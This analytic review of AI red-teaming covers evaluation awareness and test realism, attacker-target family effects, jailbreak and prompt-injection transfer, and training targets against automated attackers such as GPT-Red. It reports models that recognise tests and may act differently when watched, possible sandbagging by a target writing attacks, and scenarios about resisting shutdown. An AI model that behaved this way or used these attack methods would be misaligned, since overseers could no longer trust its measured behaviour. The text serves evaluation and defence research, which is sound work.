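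Reports on other recent models also describe the problem. Anthropic states that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and didn't always mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers to interpret the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models behave much better, because they might have learned to evade detection.

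### Simulated users and real ones

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* compares simulated users with real ones. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT, and involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The simulated ones came from five Petri scenarios that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

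The researchers gave the auditor a tool for writing more natural messages. The tool used a model that had been given many examples of real messages. The realism win rate of the user's first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance. The win rate of whole conversations didn't improve.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the new tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. But it still often cited a story that was too neat, such as a crisis that escalated in tidy steps. It rarely gave this reason when it mistook a real conversation for a test, so the neatness probably distinguishes simulated users from real ones.

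An attacker model that escalates gradually, as Crescendo does, might leave a similar pattern. The study doesn't test this, because its real users weren't trying to attack the model. Human attackers may also plan their conversations, so a neat progression might be a weaker sign of a test in a jailbreak than in a chat with someone in distress.

### Making the test harder to recognise

One remedy is to filter out the attacker's implausible actions before the target sees them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a classifier that checks each of the attacker's actions and requests a rewrite of any that look unrealistic. Anthropic also added background details to the scenarios so that the attacker had less to invent. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' measured awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

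The filter is off by default in the current software, according to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Two Petri scores may therefore come from tests that differ in realism, even if the scenarios and models are the same.

When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, they rejected invalid attacks, such as those in the wrong format for a tool's response. This filter stops the attacker from doing what a real adversary couldn't, but a valid attack can still look artificial.

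Greater realism can also lower a score by making opportunities to misbehave harder to notice. In Petri 2.0, some targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the opportunities had become less prominent and some targets had missed them. A tester who saw only the lower score could have mistaken this for better behaviour.

Critique refinement had a similar side effect on GPT-5.5. The critic's suggestions often steered the auditor away from the scenario's purpose, and the more realistic tests no longer contained the blunt provocations that had triggered much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell, while the scores of the other three targets rose. To find out how awareness affects behaviour, a tester would have to make the scenario more believable without changing what the target is asked to do.

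Another remedy is to give the auditor real material. Kissane and colleagues supplied real standing instructions, tool definitions and codebases for five scenarios that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on a programming task. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier results for this model and task, but it doesn't rule out that realism affects cheating. The judge could still identify about two thirds of the tests, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that it is in real use.

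Real material helps less when the scenario itself is suspicious. In another of their scenarios, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Real material alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material as well raised it only to 19.3%.

Testers can go further and run the target inside the software it normally runs in. Dish, an add-on to Petri, does this for coding agents, although the auditor still simulates the user and the tool results. On coding scenarios, Dish raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Even when Ahlqvist and colleagues started each test with the first message of a real coding session, neither Dish nor critique refinement, used alone, raised the win rate to 20% for either model.

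### Starting from real conversations

The most realistic tests reuse actual conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and 5.1% of the simulated ones, compared with almost 100% of those in some traditional evaluations.

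Simulating an agent is harder because its tools have to respond to whatever the new model does. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools and gave that model the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. The realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. This suggests simulated tools can be convincing if the simulator has enough real information.

These results don't transfer directly to tests with attacker models. OpenAI's method regenerates one reply, so no attacker responds to what the target says. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it presents the method as a complement to red teaming. A successful new attack could easily be that rare. A tester could start an attack in the middle of a real conversation, but the attacker's own messages might still reveal that it is a test.

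Outside testers also lack access to private conversations. When OpenAI used public WildChat conversations instead, its predictions of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. The public data are still useful to an outsider who has nothing better.

### When suspicion is the right response

A safe model should recognise an attack. If an email tells the shop assistant to send every customer's address to a stranger, the assistant should treat the request as suspicious, whether a criminal or a tester sent it. Testers therefore can't remove every suspicious feature from the test without also removing the attack.

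Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A dangerous request would look just as dangerous in real use, so a target that becomes cautious because of it would probably be cautious there too. Their argument holds only if the tasks in the test resemble those in real use. Suspicion caused by an inconsistent order database is different, because the target wouldn't see that clue if a criminal attacked a real shop.

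On ordinary coding tasks, with tools modelled closely on real ones, the best of the tested models identified the simulated session only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the models still recognised the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive.

Counts of suspicious remarks can mix suspicion of a test with suspicion of an attack. When Souly and colleagues counted mentions of a possible test, they included remarks that somebody might be trying to manipulate the model. Suspecting manipulation is a reasonable response to a real attack, so counting those remarks as a flaw in the test would exaggerate the problem.

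Real harmful requests sometimes make models suspect a test, but apparently not often. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations, the models mentioned a test about 1% of the time. If a target mentions a test in 20% of a tester's episodes, the requests alone probably don't explain the higher rate, although longer conversations also give the target more opportunities to mention one.

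To find out which kind of suspicion lowers the ASR, a tester could run the same attacks in two versions of the scenario and correct the slips in only one. If the ASR is 8% with the slips and 15% without them, the original test probably made the target look safer than it is. If both versions give 8%, the slips made little difference, but the target may still have recognised the test from the way the attacker writes.

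## When attacker and target come from the same model family

Developers often use their own models to attack their own models, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red. A *model family* is a group of models that share a developer and a line of training, such as successive versions of Claude. The *family effect* is the change in attack success rate (ASR) due to the attacker and target being related, after allowing for each model's general strength. There are good reasons to expect such an effect, but there are very few direct measurements of it, and they conflict on whether it raises or lowers ASR.

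### How being related could change the score

Related models may share blind spots, which would lower the score. If a developer's training data contained few doctored photographs, the target might accept a doctored receipt, but the attacker might never send one. An attacker from another company would be more likely to find the weakness.

Sharing a model family with the target could give an attacker inside knowledge, which would raise the score. Models with similar training may react to text in similar ways, so text that would persuade the attacker may also persuade the target. Wallace and colleagues report that one attack GPT-Red discovered, which uses text resembling the target's own reasoning, works reliably against a wide range of models. A close match may therefore not be necessary, even for an attack where it would seem to be an obvious advantage.

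An attacker trained by the target's developer may also refuse to pursue the most serious goals, which lowers the score. It would refuse them against any target, though, so most of this loss comes from a general weakness of the attacker rather than from the shared model family. A developer that tests only with its own models would still get a score that is too low.

The judge can separately distort the attack success rate. If it grades replies from its own model family more leniently or more harshly than others, the rate changes even though the attacks worked just as well.

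Some of these mechanisms raise the score and others lower it, so a measured family effect of zero could mean that none of them matters or that they cancel out.

### Isolating the effect

Suppose a tester has an attacker and a target from each of two families, A and B, and gets these invented scores:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 30% | 40% |
| Attacker B | 15% | 20% |

Attacker A does worse against its relative than against target B, which looks like a family effect. But attacker B also does worse against target A, and by the same proportion, so target A is simply harder to attack. The following ratio allows for this, with A→B standing for the ASR when A attacks B:

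family ratio = (A→A / A→B) / (B→A / B→B).

Here the ratio is (30/40) / (15/20) = 1.0, so there is no family effect. If A→A were 20%, the ratio would be (20/40) / (15/20) = 0.67, and related pairs would succeed less often than their general strength predicts.

The ratio can't show which family is responsible. Attacker A may be unusually weak against the target from its own family, scoring 20% where 30% was expected. But the ratio would also return to 1.0 if B→B were 30%, so attacker B may instead be the one that is unusually weak against its own family. Or both may perform normally against their own families, and one of them may be unusually strong against the other family. Four scores are too few to separate these explanations, because estimating the general strength of the attackers and targets uses up three of them.

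A third, unrelated family C solves the problem. It lets the tester predict each home score from away scores alone:

expected A→A = A→B × C→A / C→B.

Suppose attacker A succeeds on 40% of goals against target B, and attacker B succeeds on 15% against target A. Attacker C succeeds on 21% against A and 28% against B. Adjusting for the difference in C's results gives expected scores of 40 × 21/28 = 30% for A against A and 15 × 28/21 = 20% for B against B. If both observed scores are 20%, the effect comes from family A, because only A's score differs from the expected one.

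Ratios of percentages become misleading when the models differ greatly in strength. For example, the capability-gap formula from Panfilov and colleagues has no family term. For two models that score 0.70 and 0.87 on MMLU-Pro, it predicts an ASR of 31% when either attacks a target of equal ability, 7% when the weaker attacks the stronger, and 74% when the stronger attacks the weaker. The family ratio for these four ASRs is about 1.9, which would look like a large family effect. This happens because an ASR can't exceed 100%, so a strong attacker has little room to improve against an easy target. Replacing each ASR p with its odds, p/(1 − p), brings the ratio back to about 1.

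The ratio is also noisy. If the four results are independent and each pairing has n goals, the variance of the ratio's natural logarithm is roughly the sum of (1 − p)/(np) over the four pairings, where p is each pairing's success rate. With 100 goals per pairing, a ratio of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.43, so the tester couldn't rule out a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. The tester would need about 350 goals per pairing for the interval to exclude 1, which is more than many published tests use. Even then, a single model may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to its family, so the test should include several models from each family.

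### Attacks in a role-playing game

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*. The target models refereed a tabletop role-playing game. A player describes an action, such as jumping between wet rooftops, and the referee decides whether its success depends on a dice roll. The attacks were statements written to talk the referee out of a required roll by claiming expertise, offering fake physics or glossing over the danger. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 statements, including plain versions and harmless actions for comparison. The researchers tested all the statements on 22 target models from five families.

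Most of the apparent effect of sharing a model family is due to the attackers' general strength. Across all targets, GPT-written cases had an average failure rate of 2.1%, compared with 17.0% for Gemini-written ones. In the raw results, GPT models seem to resist their own family, since they wrongly waived the roll in 3.5% of cases written by GPT-5.4 and 19.3% of those written by the other two attackers. Gemini models seem especially vulnerable to theirs, since they waived it in 14.9% of Gemini-written cases and 3.5% of the others.

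Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how often each family would be expected to fail on its own attacks, given the attacker's strength and the family's robustness. The ratios of observed to expected failures were 1.11 for GPT, 0.88 for Claude and 1.11 for Gemini. They concluded that sharing a family had no systematic effect.

The method probably understates any effect that exists. The published ratios can be closely reproduced by using averages that include the home pairings. This compares each home score partly with itself, which pulls the ratio towards 1. A rough recalculation that excludes each family's home pairing from the average it is compared with gives about 1.2 for GPT, 0.8 for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. These ratios still fall on both sides of 1, so the conclusion about a systematic effect doesn't change. But the Gemini ratio is large enough to justify a follow-up, even though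 it is based on only three Gemini targets.

The results are also limited because each attacker wrote its own scenarios. Referees failed on 6.7% of Gemini's scenarios and 0.3% of GPT's even when the statement was plain and contained no persuasion, so some of Gemini's apparent strength as an attacker came from writing harder cases. This could also hide a family effect, because a Gemini referee may be more likely than other referees to agree with Gemini that its scenarios are risky enough to require a roll. Researchers could separate persuasion from scenario difficulty by measuring how much the persuasive versions of each scenario raise the failure rate over the plain version.

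The attacks weren't interactive either. The attackers wrote every statement in advance, so they couldn't use any insight into how a related model would respond to a particular refusal. The study is therefore decent evidence that a family's writing style doesn't generally give its attackers an advantage against related models. The styles were distinct, with Claude's claims of expertise averaging 53 tokens (words or parts of words), about twice the length of GPT's or Gemini's. The study is much weaker evidence about attackers that can adapt over twenty turns, or about jailbreaks, which Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude from their claims.

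### Studies that lack the necessary comparison

Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, tested whether models stay faithful to a text. Attackers wrote questions about a passage, some of them with a false premise, and a jury of three models decided whether the target's answer departed from the passage. The attackers received no feedback. In the English experiment, the only targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1:

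| Attacker | ASR against Llama 8B | ASR against Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Command R | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10.3% | 13.0% |

Both Llama attackers are among the three weakest. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could Llama models being bad at writing such questions. Google's Gemma did almost as badly as the smaller Llama, so an attacker can fail against these targets without being related to them. The English data can't separate the two explanations because they include no target from another family. The Arabic experiment in the same study used three models as both attackers and targets, so its data might separate them.

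Some interactive studies also have suitable designs. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), four attackers each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets, with 70 goals for each pairing. Each attacker's targets included one from its own developer. DeepSeek-R1 attacked DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 Mini attacked Grok 3, Qwen3 235B attacked Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked another copy of itself.

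However, the totals for each model can't show whether there is a family effect. DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful attacker, fully breaking at least one target on 90% of goals. DeepSeek-V3 was the most vulnerable target, fully broken by at least one attacker on 90% of goals. This could mean that DeepSeek-R1 is especially good at attacking DeepSeek-V3, or just that R1 is a strong attacker and V3 a weak target. Calculating the family ratio requires the score for each attacker-target pair.

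Even with those scores, the results of two pairings would need careful interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the three judges, so in one pairing the same model was attacker, target and judge. Qwen3 235B fully broke a target on only 13% of goals, partly because it disclosed its tactics to targets and sometimes stopped playing the attacker. A low score against Qwen3 30B would probably reflect those mistakes.

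Panfilov and colleagues may have the best existing data for testing whether attackers do better or worse against targets from their own family. They published an attack success rate (ASR) for each attacker-target pair they tested. Their attackers came from five families and had their refusal training removed, which largely rules out inherited refusals as an explanation for any difference. The final judge took no part in the attacks. For each target, researchers could fit the relationship between attacker ability and ASR using only attackers from other families, then check whether attackers from the target's own family fall above or below the fitted line.

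### A target that criticises attacks on itself

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested the closest case, in which the attacker and target are the same model. It split the attacker's work into criticism (explaining why the last attack failed) and proposal (writing the next one). Each job went either to the target, in the session where it had faced the attack, or to a separate session of the same model. The agents worked in simulated telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding systems, and the judge checked what had actually changed in the system.

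| Who criticises | Who proposes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target worked well as a critic but poorly as a proposer. When it had to write the next attack as well as the criticism, the share of tasks in which it refused rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Refusals don't explain the whole drop in attack success rate (ASR). One agent based on GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time as a proposer, but its ASR for direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, where a model underperforms without openly refusing, but they don't claim to know the model's motive.

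Within each comparison, the same model filled every role while the information in each session changed, so these differences are not a family effect. The target's session contained its tool results and, in some set-ups, its own reasoning from the failed attack. Its criticism was less useful without that reasoning. With Opus 4.7, for instance, the attack success rate for direct attacks was 42% when the critic had the reasoning and 25% when it didn't.

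An advantage that seems to come from inside knowledge may therefore come from access to the logs. A developer attacking its own model usually has them and an outsider usually doesn't, so the developer's ASR could be higher even if its attacker were unrelated to the target. To measure how much of the advantage comes from sharing a model family, researchers could give the same logs to critics from several families and have the same model write every attack.

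### Whether related models fall for the same attacks

The inside-knowledge mechanism depends on related models having similar weaknesses. Researchers can check whether they do by finding attacks that work on one model and trying them on others.

*AnchorRep* (2026) reports such a test on 19 models, using strings that the GCG search had optimised against each one. On average, the strings worked better on models from the same family as the one they were optimised against. But strings optimised against Mistral succeeded 72% of the time on NeuralChat, a related model, while strings optimised against NeuralChat succeeded only 25% of the time on Mistral. The relationship is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference, which the paper attributes to some targets being more robust than others.

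*T-MAP* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to find attacks on agents, and these attacks transferred best to models from the same family, such as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. This could be a family effect, or GPT-OSS-120B could be an easy target. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second set of attacks, found using another company's model.

Poor transfer outside a family is equally hard to interpret. *JailBound* (2026) tuned its attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, and they succeeded about 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They succeeded much more often on several open models also outside the Qwen family, so the difference in family can't fully explain the low rate on Claude. Claude may have had better safety training, or filters around the model may have blocked some of the attacks.

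An attacker can also do very well without practising on a relative of its target. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trained an attacker only against Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, then tested it on 12 targets, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. With one attempt per goal, it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of goals. The attacker apparently learned tactics that work on many kinds of model. Practising on a closer relative might have raised the success rate, but there was not much room for improvement.

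Attacks seem to differ somewhat depending on which model family wrote them. *AgentRedBench* trained a detector on attacks by two Claude models, and it caught 99.2% of attacks from the same two models but 85.5% of those from GPT-5.4-mini. Since the detector still caught most of the GPT-5.4-mini attacks, the similarities between the two families' attacks were apparently larger than the differences.

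### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier research found that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated whether they also favour other models that make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity builds on a simple formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

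Here, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how much probability they gave to each option.

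In one study, nine language models judged free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

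The judges in this study were marking correctness, so it isn't clear whether the same bias would raise or lower an ASR. A judge that overrates answers from its own model family might accept a muddled reply as a working exploit, which would raise the ASR, or find a harmful reply acceptable, which would lower it. In the English experiment by Alotaibi and colleagues, the two Llama judges flagged 11% to 19% of the Llama targets' answers as unfaithful, while no other individual judge flagged more than 9.4%. The Llama judges were therefore harsher on their own family than the other judges were, but all the answers came from Llama models, so they may be just as strict with other models.

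A biased judge doesn't necessarily create a false family effect. In the invented example with scores of 30%, 40%, 15% and 20%, if a judge from family A scores every attack and misses a third of the successes against target A, the recorded A→A falls to 20% and B→A to 10%. The family ratio is still 1.0 because both attackers' scores against target A fall by the same proportion. If each attacker is instead paired with a judge from its own family, and each judge misses a third of the successes against the target from that family, A→A falls to 20% and B→B to about 13%, which gives a ratio of 0.44. Two companies that each tested both models with their own attacker and judge could get this result even if the attacks had no family effect.

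Using one final judge for every pairing avoids most of this problem. The judge that guides the attacker during the search seems to matter less. When Panfilov and colleagues changed that judge but kept the same attacker, the attack success rate (ASR) after 25 attempts stayed nearly constant, because a separate judge checked every attempt afterwards.

### Relatives from different companies

Choosing an attacker from a different company than the target's doesn't guarantee that the two models are unrelated. For example, Alotaibi and colleagues tested ALLaM, an Arabic model whose developers started most versions from the weights of Meta's Llama 2.

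Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), can create a similar relationship without any shared weights. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether a student comes to share its teacher's weaknesses.

The researchers first measured how similarly two models represent text internally. They ran the same 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and, for every prompt, listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly to it. The similarity score is the overlap between the two models' lists, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In every pair of very similar models, prompts that worked well on one tended to work on the other. Some dissimilar models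 also shared many weaknesses, so a low similarity score doesn't prove that two models' weaknesses are independent.

In the distillation experiment, students learned from teachers in other families, using only the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless requests. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. Distillation within a family barely changed the similarity, possibly because those models were already about as similar as they could get.

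This experiment used fixed prompts and optimised strings, so it doesn't show that a distilled model would be a better interactive attacker against its teacher. It does show that training on a model's ordinary answers is enough to pass on some of the structure that jailbreaks exploit, and you can't tell from a company's name whose answers its models learned from.

An undisclosed relationship between models can also lead testers to attribute the effect to the wrong family. In the example with three families, attacker C succeeded on 21% of goals against target A, and the tester correctly traced the effect to A. Suppose instead that C had learned from A's output and shared A's blind spots, so that it succeeded on only 14%. The expected A→A rate would then be 40 × 14/28 = 20%, the same as the observed rate, so A would seem to have no family effect. The expected B→B rate would be 15 × 28/14 = 30%,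 so B's observed 20% would look suspiciously low.

Strong models with no known common origin may also share blind spots. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not carry over to attacks. If it does, the family ratio would miss these shared blind spots, because it only detects blind spots that are shared more within a family than across families. Attackers from four companies could all overlook the same weakness, and the ratio could still be exactly 1.

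Testers could therefore measure how similar each attacker and target are, instead of only recording whether they have the same developer. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the models' internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Goel and colleagues' method needs only the models' answers, so testers could apply it to any model that can answer multiple-choice questions.

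## When the target has been trained against the attacker that tests it

Suppose the shop's developer uses an attacker model that often poses as a manager. The model writes a thousand attacks, the developer trains the assistant to resist them, and the same model then tests the assistant. The assistant may have learned to protect the PIN from everybody or only to refuse anyone who claims to be a manager. Its score could be equally good either way.

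An attacker that played no part in the training can distinguish the two. These invented attack success rates (ASRs) show how:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker that supplied the training data | 40% | 2% |
| Unrelated attacker | 30% | 24% |

The training attacker's success rate fell by 95%, but the unrelated attacker's fell by only 20%. If the unrelated attacker's rate had dropped to 3%, the developer could reasonably conclude that the training had made the assistant safer in general. A developer who has only the first row can't tell which of these happened.

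Choosing between finished versions of a model can cause a milder form of the same problem. If a developer builds ten versions and releases the one with the lowest ASR against a particular attacker, the choice favours versions that happen to resist that attacker, even if none of them was trained on its attacks.

A thought experiment in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why training against a test is worse than using it only afterwards. Suppose 90% of a developer's ideas for training an AI produce a misaligned one, and a test classifies both aligned and misaligned AIs correctly 90% of the time. If the developer uses the test only after training, half of the AIs that pass are aligned. But if a tiny change is enough to make any misaligned AI pass, training the AI to pass will tend to produce that change, so the chance that it is aligned stays near 10%. This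 is probably too pessimistic for prompt injection, where resistance to one attacker should carry over at least partly to others.

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) gives a small example of safety training that only partly carried over to unseen questions. GPT-6.1 Sol retrained a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that no longer refused harmful requests. It could check its progress on 338 questions as often as it liked, while another 337 from the same two benchmarks stayed hidden until the end. On the hidden questions, the number of judgments that the model had given harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to 1. But refusals of harmless requests rose by 7.2 percentage points, exceeding the five-point limit that GPT-6.1 Sol had used to choose the winning version.

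### How GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI's GPT-Red both supplied training attacks for GPT-5.6 and tested the result. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through *self-play*, in which an attacker and its targets train at the same time. Wallace and colleagues describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. The system picks a task and one of several targets.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target leak a password.
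3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the target and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks give no reward to attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The target continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the target earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

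GPT-Red's training targets included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red completed this training before OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 had an advantage in the test because it was the last to adapt. In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate fell when the target learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. GPT-5.6 was tested straight after training on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red's success rate may have been temporarily low for the same reason. GPT-Red could still try out draft attacks on GPT-5.6 during the test, but further training against GPT-5.6 would have let it adapt much more.

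### What OpenAI held out

A *held-out attack* is one that the developer deliberately keeps out of the target's training so that it can be used for testing. OpenAI held out several kinds of material:

- **Strong attacks:** OpenAI measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- **Datasets:** In each broad area, such as web search, it kept one set of tasks out of training.
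- **A domain:** It kept agentic coding out of the training entirely.
- **A red-teaming exercise:** GPT-Red attacked each main model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the internal replica of Gray Swan's contest.
- **Human attacks:** OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written during that contest.

The results below include a separate test of direct prompt injections, which GPT-Red ran in task environments that OpenAI had also held out.

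| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, during the test | The task environments | 99.95% resisted |
| Contest replica | GPT-Red, during the test | The scenarios and goals | ASR below 4% |
| Hardest held-out sets | Saved attacks that had worked before | Stronger attacks, other datasets or a whole domain | 50% to 89% resisted |
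| Contest attacks | People, in 2025 | The scenarios and the attackers | 100% resisted |

GPT-5.6's results don't get steadily worse as the tests move further from its training. It did worst on the saved attacks, probably because OpenAI had selected attacks known to work. The two live tests, by contrast, average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the poor ones. Because the tests differ in difficulty as well as in distance from the training, they can't show how quickly GPT-5.6's resistance declines as attacks become less familiar.

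### What each result supports

The 99.95% figure is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's typical direct injections, even in tasks it hasn't practised. It is a poor guide to how well the model resists other attackers, including closely related ones. OpenAI saved attacks from an earlier training run that specialised in imitating the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these, so it failed about 80 times as often as it did against GPT-Red's direct injections. Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI collected the saved attacks. GPT-5.6 is still much better against this type of attack than GPT-5.1, which resisted only 5.2% of them.

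The result below 4% shows that GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red carries over to new scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports exact rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the Sol, Terra and Luna versions, from OpenAI's August update. These are averages over attempts, so an attacker who kept trying would be more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 18 attempts would give about even odds.

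Wallace and colleagues argue that the test overstates how successful real attackers would be because it leaves out the filters and other protections around the model. That is a fair point about the finished product, but another attacker might still do better than GPT-Red under the same conditions.

The saved attacks are the most informative of the automated tests. GPT-5.6's resistance to them rose above 50% during training, although it was not trained on any of them. Training on weaker attacks therefore seems to have helped against stronger ones and in new kinds of task.

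However, the strategies may not have been new. GPT-Red wrote both the weaker and the stronger halves, so the stronger half could contain the same strategies, used more skilfully. *TRACER* (2026), which presents a training method against indirect prompt injections, acknowledges a similar limitation. Its training and test attacks differ in wording but belong to the same broad families. It therefore describes its main result as robustness to known or family-matched attacks, and says that stronger adaptive attacks still expose weaknesses.

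The replayed human attacks are the only test of indirect injections in the table that doesn't depend on an OpenAI attacker. They show that attacks people wrote for earlier models no longer work, but not what the same people could do if they could see GPT-5.6's replies and try again. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an adaptive attacker, describes a fixed set of attacks as measuring robustness to a "frozen distribution". The defence MetaSecAlign, for example, held up under static attacks but collapsed under an adaptive one.

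For direct injections, OpenAI also used TensorTrust, an outside collection of attacks from an online game. GPT-5.6 did better on it than GPT-5.1, but TensorTrust is also a fixed set.

### How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red

Many things changed between OpenAI's releases, so the results can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI did check whether GPT-5.6 had become harder to attack because it was refusing legitimate requests or had lost ability, and found no sign of either.

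The contest replica also lacks a clear comparison model that had not been trained on such attacks. According to the paper, OpenAI had used forerunners of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, though the announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the start. The replica results begin with GPT-5.3, so by the paper's account every model in them had already trained on attacks from a similar source.

The ideal comparison would be with a second GPT-5.6 trained the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks. Training one would be very expensive, but Wallace and colleagues ran a similar, smaller experiment. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts on the target, and one that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust target.

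The result is encouraging, but the test may have favoured self-play. OpenAI's suite for direct injections has six benchmarks, and five of them contain attacks from its own attackers, mostly ones it had trained. A target trained against a similar attacker would have an advantage on those five. Separate results for TensorTrust, where people wrote the attacks, would be a better check.

### Anthropic's Anvil

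Anthropic faces the same problem with Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that it described in November 2026. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each revises its attacks based on how the target responds. It mainly attacks *classifiers*, separate filters meant to catch dangerous exchanges. Anthropic uses Anvil both to find weaknesses in its classifiers and to compare new versions of them, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report.

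Anvil is a strong attacker. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares it with participants in bug bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

Anthropic checked one set of classifier updates in three ways, which gives an unusually good view of how much the choice of test matters. The classifiers try to stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. 智东西 reports these changes:

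| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half of its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
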